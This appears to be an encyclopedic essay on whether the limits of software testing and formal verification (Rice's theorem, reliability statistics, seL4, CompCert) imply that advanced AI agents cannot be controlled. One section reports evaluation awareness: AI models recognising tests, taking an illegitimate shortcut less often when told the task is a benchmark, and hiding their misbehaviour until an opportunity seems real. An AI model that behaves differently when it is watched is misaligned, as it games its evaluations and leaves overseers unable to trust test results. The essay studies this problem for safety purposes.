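# Whether limits on software verification imply limits on controlling advanced AI agents

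## The argument from software verification to AI control

Software verification is the branch of computer science concerned with showing that a program meets its specification. Practitioners test programs by running them on chosen inputs, and they prove programs correct by reasoning mathematically about the code. Testers can seldom try every input, and a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that no single algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it meets its specification. Because AI systems are programs, some writers conclude from these limits that people will never fully control the most capable AI agents. Others accept the mathematics but deny that this conclusion follows.

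Part of the disagreement is about what control means. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast, attributes the differences less to moral conflict than to competing causal models, forecasts, and conceptions of intelligence and control. The terms therefore need defining first, and a very small program is enough to do that.

### Terms, and a program that plays tic-tac-toe

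A program is a finite set of instructions that a computer carries out. An agent is a program that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) describes this process as a series of cycles. In cycle *k*, the agent issues an action *y<sub>k</sub>* that depends on the history, which is the record of all actions and observations so far. The environment then returns a new observation *x<sub>k</sub>*.

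In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) gives a static tic-tac-toe program as the easy case of AI control, writing that developers can verify it from its source code and that it is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". The paper does not work through the example, but doing so takes only a few steps. One such program always moves first and looks up each of its moves in a fixed table. Its actions are its own marks on the board, and its observations are the opponent's marks.

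A specification states exactly what a program must or must not do. Jilk represents one as a set *G* of acceptable histories. If *P*(*h*) is the action the agent chooses after history *h*, the agent meets the specification when, for every *h* in *G* and every possible next observation *x*, adding *P*(*h*) and then *x* to *h* gives a history that is also in *G*. Some histories must lie outside *G*, since otherwise the specification forbids nothing, and the agent must always have an acceptable action. For example, if a tic-tac-toe program must mark only empty squares and never lose, *G* has to exclude more than the histories that end in a loss. It must also exclude those in which the opponent threatens to complete two lines at once and no single move can save the program.

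Verification means showing, by tests or by proof, that a program meets its specification. Here the table fixes the program's moves and only the opponent's vary. The opponent has eight squares to choose from on the first turn, then six, then four, then two, so there are at most 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 384 different games. A computer can play all of them in an instant. If the program loses none and never marks an occupied square, it meets the specification, and the tests amount to a proof because they leave no case out. They also supply a guarantee, which is an assurance, given before the program runs, that it will never violate its specification. (The assurance does assume that the computer follows the table faithfully.)

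Validation is the separate task of showing that the specification captures what people want. A parent may want a program that sometimes lets a small child win. For that parent, the program with the perfect record is the wrong one, and replaying the 384 games will not reveal this.

Control is the ability of people to keep an agent's behaviour within limits they set, including by correcting or stopping it. The owner of the tic-tac-toe program can edit the table or close the window without having checked a single game. Even in this simple case, controlling a program is different from having a guarantee about it, though it may be impossible to have one without the other when an agent can resist correction.

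Yampolskiy uses a more demanding notion of control. He defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for the order, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout. Explicit control keeps the passenger in charge but risks a crash, while delegated control removes the passenger's authority. Yampolskiy argues that none of the four provides both safety and control with complete certainty.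 A person could lack control in that sense and still be quite able to correct or stop the car.

### The four premises

The argument from verification to control does not appear anywhere as a single chain. Its parts lie in the 2022 paper and in an earlier one, Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*. Let an advanced agent be one that learns, and that acts across an open range of situations with at least human ability. The argument is then as follows:

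- **Premise 1.** No testing or proof can guarantee that software in general behaves as intended.
- **Premise 2.** An advanced agent is software to which this applies.
- **Premise 3.** Controlling an agent requires a guarantee of its behaviour in advance.
- **Premise 4.** Control short of a guarantee is not enough.
- **Conclusion.** People cannot control advanced agents.

Yampolskiy's 2016 paper supports premise 1 mainly with a regress argument. A proof deserves no more trust than the person or program that checked it, and that checker needs checking in turn, so confidence can grow without ever reaching certainty. Yampolskiy adds that ordinary software is full of errors, with estimates ranging from 2.3 to 50 per thousand lines of code. Premise 2 follows in the same paper almost directly from classifying AI as "one particular type of software". AI also learns new behaviours and acts with some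 autonomy in novel situations, which if anything makes it harder to verify than other software.

The phrase "software in general" is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of any program, but Yampolskiy's own tic-tac-toe program is a counterexample. The regress does not answer this counterexample. Whoever checks the 384 games may make a mistake, so the regress applies to the tic-tac-toe program as much as to a superintelligence and cannot explain why one is harder to verify than the other. The phrase could also mean that no method works for all programs. Premise 1 is then true, but the fact that an agent is software does not show that our methods fail for that agent. Premise 2 would need support from something more specific about advanced agents, such as their size, the way they learn, or the openness of the world they act in.

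Premise 3 gets the least explicit defence. In the 2016 paper, Yampolskiy proposes that capability and control trade off against each other, so that a more capable agent is less likely to be "predictable, controllable or verifiable". He lists these three properties together without arguing that a lack of verifiability leads to a lack of control. The later paper comes closer to making that connection. Yampolskiy writes there that remaining in control means having the final say in what the system does or doesn't do, and that control requires the capability to set any of its values or goals. Under this definition, even a single unforeseen violation is a lapse in control, which helps explain why one would want a guarantee.

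Premises 1 to 3 already entail the conclusion. Premise 4 addresses the objection to premise 3 that control comes in degrees. Yampolskiy replies that for potential existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". Readers who accept this along with premises 1 and 2 must accept that people cannot control advanced agents *well enough*, even if they reject premise 3.

In the 2022 paper, Yampolskiy considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself by rewriting its own code, because a solution there would also cover the easier problems. But showing that the worst case has no solution would not show that the easier problems have none, and he leaves those to future work. A conclusion about advanced agents as a class therefore requires the premises to hold for much less extreme systems. The paper also contains arguments that do not depend on verification and would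 stand even if the argument from verification failed. One is that an agent given the order "Disobey!" goes against it whether it obeys or refuses. Another is that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones.

### One result, different conclusions

Jilk proves that no general automated procedure can verify that an agent always follows a given set of rules, so long as the rules forbid something and can always be followed. It may still be possible to prove by hand that a particular agent complies. For example, an agent that never acts trivially complies with rules against bad actions. Jilk thinks a proof by hand would be extremely laborious for an agent with general intelligence, and developers would have to redo it each time they changed the code. The proof would also cover only the agent's actions, not their effects in the physical world. Jilk therefore recommends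 that people who write about the safety of general AI give up "language of certainty", words like "guarantee", "ensure" and "prove", though they can still improve the odds of safety.

Yampolskiy cites this result to support the claim that AI is unverifiable, and again in arguing that advanced AI can never be fully controllable. Jilk and Yampolskiy therefore agree on the mathematics, and largely on premises 1 and 2 as they apply to general AI. They disagree about what the lack of a guarantee implies. Jilk holds that measuring risks against a standard of perfect safety draws effort away from "that which we can actually control". This comes close to denying premise 4, and it is also hard to reconcile with premise 3, since it assumes that some control is possible without certainty. Yampolskiy also says that safety work can make AI safer in proportion to the effort, and calls for more of it, but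 holds that safer AI would still fall short of what the stakes demand.

Other writers object to an earlier step in the argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of whom Yampolskiy quotes, hold that the limits concern arbitrary programs, whereas engineers can choose which program they build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but that developers can construct provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned. Yampolskiy concedes the point in theory but doubts that it will matter in practice.

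Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three conclusions as one. They are:

- that no universal checker exists, meaning a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every program;
- that nobody can guarantee the safety of some given agent;
- that people cannot control any agent.

No universal checker exists, yet the tic-tac-toe program has a guarantee and its owner can switch it off. The absence of a universal checker therefore does not imply that a particular program cannot be guaranteed or controlled. Rice's theorem implies that every checker fails on some program. The claim that a given agent is beyond guarantee is much stronger, because it requires every method to fail on that same program.

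*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a gatekeeper who may run only programs that never open a certain safe, and who must judge each program from its code alone. One program searches the even numbers from four upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. It is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. No gatekeeper can certify it at present because the conjecture is unproven, but a proof of the conjecture would certify it at once. That no rulebook covers all safe programs does not settle whether this one has a proof. The paper "does not claim that gatekeeping is hopeless", and shows that a gatekeeper can still work from a checkable list that includes every program they must admit and none they must refuse.

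The lack of a guarantee also does not entail a lack of control unless premise 3 is true. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that nobody can reliably guarantee the alignment of AI systems across open-ended conditions of use, but grants that the worst-case theorems do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Großmann still counts alignment as an important form of risk control, alongside political and institutional measures. These claims are compatible with advanced agents being controllable.

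The full conclusion thus depends on two kinds of claim. Premises 1 and 2 are about what testing and proof can establish, which computer scientists have studied a good deal. Premises 3 and 4 are about what control is and how much of it people need. The sections below discuss the premises in order, starting with the evidence that testing can give for premise 1.

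## What testing can show about software and about agents

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. One failed test proves that a program violates its specification, but a passed test proves only that the program behaved correctly that time and provides little evidence about similar inputs. An engineer who has loaded a beam with ten tonnes can infer that it will hold nine. Software seldom permits this kind of inference. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that digital systems lack the continuity this inference requires, and that they fail because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than too much of an identifiable stress.

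The tic-tac-toe program with its 384 games is an exception only because its table is fixed. If the program also read the computer's clock and moved at random after a certain date, it would win or draw all 384 games before that date and might lose afterward. A tester who checked only the 384 games would have left out one of the program's inputs, the date.

### Counting paths

Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, show how quickly exhaustive testing becomes impossible. They count paths, which are the different sequences of instructions a program can follow. Each point at which the program takes one of two branches can double the number of paths, so *n* independent branches give 2<sup>*n*</sup> paths. Their example, a program of 1,000 lines with a branch every ten lines, has 2<sup>100</sup> paths, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Testing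 them all at one path per second would take roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. (Symons and Horner put it above ten trillion, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Even if each test took only as long as light needs to cross one metre, testing them all would take about ten thousand times the age of the universe. A 1,000-line program is also very short compared with Linux, which has at least a million lines.

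The formula can overstate the number of paths, because branches in real programs often depend on one another and many combinations never occur. But testing a path once does not show that it is correct. For example, an instruction that divides by *x* may work for every value except zero.

Symons and Horner also argue that statistics cannot make up for the paths that testing misses. Standard statistical inference requires errors to follow a probability distribution, and they hold that nobody can ensure this for all software. If so, a long trial run would be little evidence about the paths it missed. Their argument seems too strong, because the randomness can come from the inputs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, note that a program is simply correct or incorrect, but its environment supplies a random sequence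 of inputs, so its errors arrive at random. If testers draw inputs at random from those of actual use, they can estimate how often the program fails in that use without knowing its paths, much as a pollster can estimate a vote without interviewing most voters. They can't learn from this estimate where the faults are, or how often the program would fail if people used it differently.

### How much testing a failure rate requires

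Let *p* be the probability that a program fails on an input drawn from its normal use. The probability that it passes *n* such tests in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If it receives *K* inputs per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*Kt*</sup>. For small *p*, this is very nearly *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, where *r* = *Kp* is the failure rate per hour.

Now suppose that the program has run for *t* hours without failing, and that a tester wants to conclude that its failure rate is below *r*. If the rate were *r* or higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. The tester picks a small probability *a* of being fooled in this way, and tests for long enough that *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> = *a*. Solving for *t* gives

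*t* = −ln(*a*) / *r*.

For 99% confidence, *a* is 0.01 and −ln(*a*) is about 4.6. Showing a failure rate below 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour therefore takes 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 525,000 years. The 99% means that a program with a failure rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> or worse would have at least a 99% chance of failing during such a test, not that the program has a 99% probability of being good enough.

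| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free testing needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 6 months |
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 5.3 years |
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 53 years |
| 10<sup>−7</sup> | 5,300 years |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 525,000 years |

Running many copies at once divides the time by the number of copies, but 10,000 copies would still need 53 years for the last row. Raising confidence from 99% to 99.9% adds comparatively little, only 50% more testing. If the program fails during the test and someone repairs it, a strict tester has to start over, because the repair can introduce a new fault of any severity.

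The figure of 10<sup>−9</sup> comes from civil aviation, where it is the usual limit on catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider it excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli consider a slightly different test, in which the program runs until it first fails. For a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> on a ten-hour flight, they expect this to take over a million years with one copy of the program and 114 years with 10,000. They also consider repairing bugs during testing, using reliability growth models, which extrapolate the trend in the failure rate as testers remove bugs. For one program in their data, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to under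 0.001 over the first six bugs. According to the fitted trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, such diminishing returns occur because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, and the ones that remain cause failures less and less often. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

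They also derive the limit in a Bayesian way, treating probability as an observer's degree of belief. Under their model, an observer who starts with no opinion and watches a program run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure should assign a probability of *t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*) to its surviving another *t* hours. The observer should therefore give the program even odds of running for as long again as it already has, and would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of surviving a billion more.

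Testing can give useful reliability estimates when failure rates are moderate, as the first rows of the table show. Yampolskiy's case for unverifiability quotes a remark that, since comprehensive testing is impossible, "only very vague estimates" of a program's reliability are possible, which is false for such rates. Tests can also sometimes run much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, testing to the aviation standard takes only 1.3 years, though they add that the systems that fly aircraft are not this slow. Looking back after two decades, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) observes that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and calls it absurd to claim one numerical limit for all systems. Simulated tests are still only reliable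 if the simulator is accurate and the program's answers are judged correctly. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

### Evidence from outside the test

Even if testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, engineers may have other grounds for believing in them, such as a company's unbroken record of success with many similar systems built using the same methods. Littlewood and Strigini treat each project as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success. If an observer starts out ignorant of that chance and then sees *n* successes in *n* projects, the probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 20 successes, there is still almost a 5% chance (1/22) that the next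 system falls short. The calculation is probably too optimistic, since it assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

A strong prior belief can shorten the testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from that belief. In one example, an observer wants to be 50% confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. An observer who reaches 50% after a test with no failures would typically have started at 46%, so the test added only four percentage points. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) accepts that such claims will always depend partly on expert judgment, and tries to make the role of that judgment explicit and conservative.

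Redundancy looks more promising. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one run in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, this is about 10<sup>−8</sup> failures per hour. Testers could check the one-in-a-million figure for each version in under two months.

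All of this depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version gets an input wrong, another probably will too. Testing also cannot establish independence at the level required. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. If they were independent, joint failures would be about a thousand times rarer. But even at the higher rate, a tester who watched for a century would most likely see no joint failures, and so could not tell that the versions were not independent.

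Engineers can use redundancy without measuring this dependence. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood extend a method that Littlewood developed with John Rushby for systems with two channels, one highly reliable and the other possibly free of faults. Suppose the first channel fails on one demand in 10,000, and the second has a one-in-100 chance of containing any fault. Whether the second contains a fault does not vary from one demand to the next, so the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. The one-in-100 figure still has to be justified. Proofs would be the natural evidence, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

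The remaining option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions into separate, simple subsystems and designing the surroundings so that no program has to be extraordinarily reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Testers can check that figure with about 46,000 representative demands, and other safety mechanisms must provide any further protection needed. This approach limits what the system can do. An agent that must handle an open range of tasks can hardly be simple, although a mechanism for shutting it down might be.

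Regulators have largely accepted that testing cannot confirm very low failure rates in software. The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the ground that no available method yields enough confidence, and prescribe good practice instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, while recognizing that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. People therefore already fly in aircraft whose software carries no guarantee from testing. Premises 3 and 4 bear on whether they are right to accept that risk and whether the same attitude would suit advanced AI.

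### What changes when the system is an agent

The arithmetic is the same for agents, but each test has to be a whole episode, from the first instruction to the last action, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. If 46,000 representative episodes pass without a violation, a tester can be 99% confident that fewer than one episode in 10,000 contains one. That still allows up to 100 episodes with violations a day if people run the agent a million times daily.

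The formula also depends on conditions that agents are less likely to meet than flight software is. The tests must be a fair sample of actual use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability can differ greatly between users, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. A flight controller has a fairly well-defined job, but people give a general agent tasks that its testers never thought of, and some deliberately search for inputs that make it misbehave. The agent must also stay the same. If it learns from use, or its developer retrains it, the record of failure-free operation applies only to the earlier version.

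A further condition is that the system must not behave differently because it is being tested. This is so obvious for most software that the classic papers on testing hardly discuss it. The tic-tac-toe program that reads the clock violates the condition in a crude way. An AI model can violate it by working out from a task's content that the task is probably a test, then behaving differently. Researchers call the ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness.

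Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has grown quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rate of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. Later measurements, made with other methods, are much higher. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute that Anthropic published in the system card (the developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a tester who only reads what the model writes would miss nearly all of it.

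Anthropic also examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Investigators with interpretability tools, which read those states, reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports, citing the system card, that 43% of the transcripts scored high enough to link this awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent Claude models. These percentages are not comparable with the 80% above, which measured recognition whether or not it affected behaviour. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes.

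Recognizing a test biases the statistics only if the model then behaves differently. There is less evidence on this point, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. The available evidence suggests that models behave better when they know they are being tested. Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). This was a few days' work in a single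 environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Apollo Research (2026), a safety research organization, concludes that evaluation awareness undermines evaluations as evidence, since a model capable of deception could appear benign in tests and act differently once deployed. How much it undermines them depends on how the recognition works. In a simple case, an agent recognizes a share *q* of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in the rest as often as it does in real use. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − *q*) times its real one, so testers need 1 / (1 − *q*) times as many failure-free tests to reach the same conclusion. If *q* is 0.8, the 46,000 episodes become 230,000. If it is 0.99, they become 4.6 million, and if the agent recognizes every test, no number of tests is enough.

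This simple case could be too pessimistic, because an agent that often suspects a test may also do so in real use and behave well there too. The relevant quantity is the difference between how often it suspects a test during tests and how often it does so in real use, and the published percentages mostly cover the former. The case could also be too optimistic, because some tests may be easier to recognize than others. Testers cannot stage a real opportunity to do serious damage, so the most important tests may be the easiest to recognize. An agent that misbehaved only when it was sure the opportunity was real could pass any number of staged tests, and multiplying by 1 / (1 − *q*) would not correct for that. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves a related theorem about checkers that see only finitely much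 of a changing system's behaviour.

Even with evaluation awareness, the formula still bounds the failure rate under test conditions, but applying that bound to real use requires separate evidence. Failed tests are still mostly as informative, since an agent that breaks a rule while it suspects a test has still broken the rule. Records of real use avoid the problem of staging and sample the right conditions, at least until those conditions change. But they contain only failures that have already happened to someone, so they come too late for failures that must not happen even once.

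## What a proof about a program covers and what it leaves out

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, even infinitely many of them. In formal verification, someone writes a specification and a description of the program in the same mathematical language, then proves that every possible run of the program meets the specification. If the proof succeeds, nobody needs billions of hours of testing to rule out violations of the specification.

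### Proving four lines of code

The program takes a whole number *C*, which is at least 2, and splits it into two factors:

```
a = 2
while a does not divide C: a = a + 1
b = C / a
return a, b
```

Given 15, it tries 2, then 3, and returns 3 and 5.

The work begins with a specification that, for every whole number *C* ≥ 2, the program stops and returns whole numbers *a* and *b* such that *a* × *b* = *C*. The next step is to model the program without the physical computer. The model has only the current values of *C*, *a* and *b*, which can be any size, and each line of code is a rule for changing them.

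The proof uses an invariant, which is a statement that is true every time the computer reaches a certain point in the program. Here the point is the test in the second line, and the invariant is 2 ≤ *a* ≤ *C*. It is true at the first test because *a* is 2. If it is true at one test and *a* does not divide *C*, then *a* cannot equal *C*, since every number divides itself. So *a* is smaller than *C*, *a* + 1 is at most *C*, and the invariant is true at the next test too. Because *a* grows by one in each round and never passes *C*, the loop must end. When it ends, *a* divides *C*, so *b* is a whole number and *a* × *b* = *C*. McCarthy (1989) says in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct in this way, and that Robert Floyd published the general method in 1967.

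Finally, someone rewrites the argument so that each step applies a logical rule from a fixed list, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step. The checker does not have to find the proof, and it works the same way whatever the proof is for.

A user can still be disappointed. Given 7, the program returns 7 and 1, which meets the specification but is useless to someone who wants smaller factors. If the first line were *a* = 1, the program would return 1 and *C* for every input, and it would still meet the specification. The example comes from Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, who then adds the requirement that neither factor be 1, and notes that a program could now answer −1 and −14 when given 14. (For a prime such as 7, negative answers are the only ones left.)

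The model can also be wrong about the computer. Many machines store a whole number in 32 bits, and some drop whatever does not fit. Given 4,294,967,310, such a machine would store 14 and return 2 and 7. The proof would still be valid, but it is about a computer with unlimited room for numbers. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the processor, might also translate the second line wrongly, or the checker might have a bug and accept a step that does not follow.

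A proof about a program takes for granted the hardware, the compiler, the proof checker and the assumptions in the model, which together are called the trusted base. No proof about the program can show that its specification is the right one, which has to be established separately through validation.

### The classic objections

Smith was concerned mainly with the model of the world behind a program. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who assessed the threat disbelieved the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. Smith argues that a proof would probably not have prevented the false alarm, because designers who had not thought of the moon would have left it out of the specification too. A proof shows only that two descriptions,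 the program and the specification, agree with each other, and both rest on the same simplified model. Smith would therefore replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

Designers cannot avoid gaps in a specification just by being more careful. A buyer can specify a refrigerator's temperature, volume and power use, but would hardly think to add that it must not throw objects when someone opens the door. Anticipating every such requirement is far harder for an agent whose specification has to describe harm in the physical world.

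In Smith's account, proof can even conflict with control. Nobody can prove much about what human operators will do, so designers who want a proof have a reason to leave the operators out. But at Thule, what mattered was that the operators were free to disregard the system. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had already described a similar problem in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They called it the Titanic effect, in which designers who are convinced that a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, and when it does fail, it fails massively. They quote the designers of a programming language for verified software, who made no special provision for handling errors because verified programs should not have any.

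De Millo and colleagues' central argument is about how people come to believe a proof. Mathematicians trust a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, restated it and used the result elsewhere. Even then they can be wrong, as they were for eleven years about Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof. Nobody will ever read it, so in their view nobody has grounds to believe it. They add that real specifications are as messy as real programs (the French railways had more than 3,000 pay rates), and that changing one line may mean starting the proof again. They predict that for real software the verifier will never print "VERIFIED". A *Letter to the Editor* in reply credits them with excellent observations but complains that they left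 only two choices, ignoring verification or believing in it as its most naive proponents did.

*Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988) argues that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are abstract, but that a program running on a machine is part of the physical world, where knowledge is never certain. A completely reliable method of guaranteeing the program's performance is therefore, in Fetzer's words, "not even a theoretical possibility". In *Editorial Process Verification*, a group of computer scientists replied that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. The writings of C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, partly support this reply. He had called programming an exact science, but he also wrote, in a passage collected in the University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?*, that proofs of the program, compiler and hardware would give a confidence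 "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise 1989) takes a position between the two sides. It treats verification as applied mathematics, whose theorems are about a model and hold for the real machine to the extent that the model fits it. Models of computers fit better than most, since people designed the computers and understand them well. This seems the right answer to Fetzer, whose argument applies equally to bridges and to the tic-tac-toe program. No machine has ever had a guarantee that holds even when its hardware breaks, so if premise 1 is about that kind of guarantee, it is true for a reason that has nothing to do with AI. A proof can guarantee that a program will never violate its specification as long as the trusted base holds. The value of this guarantee depends on how often trusted bases fail, and there has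 been evidence about that since 2009.

### What happened with verified systems

De Millo and colleagues wrote in 1979 that nobody had verified a working system. In 1985, Smith put the limit of verification at programs of several hundred lines. In 2009, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported in *seL4* that they had verified an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covers 7,500 of them.

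Klein and colleagues described the seL4 kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a more detailed specification that includes all the data structures, and the C code itself. They proved that each specification permits everything the level below it can do, so the C code never departs from the abstract specification. They assumed nothing about the programs that run on top of the kernel, so the proof holds even if those programs are buggy or malicious. An unverified agent running on seL4 could not make the kernel break its specification, but it could still do any harm that the specification allows.

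The seL4 proof runs to 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages. It took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into proving seL4 itself and the rest into reusable tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a second kernel of this kind would take six.

Use of the kernel and work on a version for other processors had uncovered 16 defects in the code before its verification began in earnest. Verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors or a misread specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Klein and colleagues also recorded what it cost to repair the proof after changing the kernel:

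| Change to the kernel | Extent of the change | Cost of verifying again |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimizations | Small | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new operation that combines existing ones | One day to design and write | Under one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype's code modified, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Under 5% of the code | About one person-year |

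The last row supports De Millo and colleagues' point that a small change can take a lot of work. But that change took 17% of the original effort, so they were wrong to see no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original. None of these changes resembles retraining a neural network, however, which can alter all of its numerical settings at once.

In 2009 the trusted base included the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor), about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware. It has since shrunk. On some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled program matches the C code. As microkerneldude explains, this also removes the risk that the compiler writers and kernel writers understood C differently. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains, including the start-up code, the remaining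 assembly code, the management of fast temporary memory, and devices that can write to memory without going through the processor. A separate proof that programs cannot read each other's secrets does not cover leaks through timing.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in its verified code in more than 15 years of use. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the developers' account of their own product, and they count only departures from the specification as defects, not unwelcome behaviour that the specification allows. The project also runs hundreds of tests on every change, some of them to check whether the specification matches what the developers intended, which is a sensible precaution against overconfidence in the proof.

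In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote a tool that generates random C programs, ran them through many compilers, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs over three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. Its bugs were in a front end that the proof did not then cover, and in a formal model of the processor that left out a limit on the size of a number. They found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, where all the other compilers had them. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they could not make the development version of CompCert produce wrong code.

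*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate several computers over a network. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Most were at the boundary where verified code relies on unverified code, for example to send messages or save files, and the others were in specifications and verification tools. The researchers then built a testing tool for these places that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A proof therefore helps testers even where it does not apply, because it shows where faults can still be.

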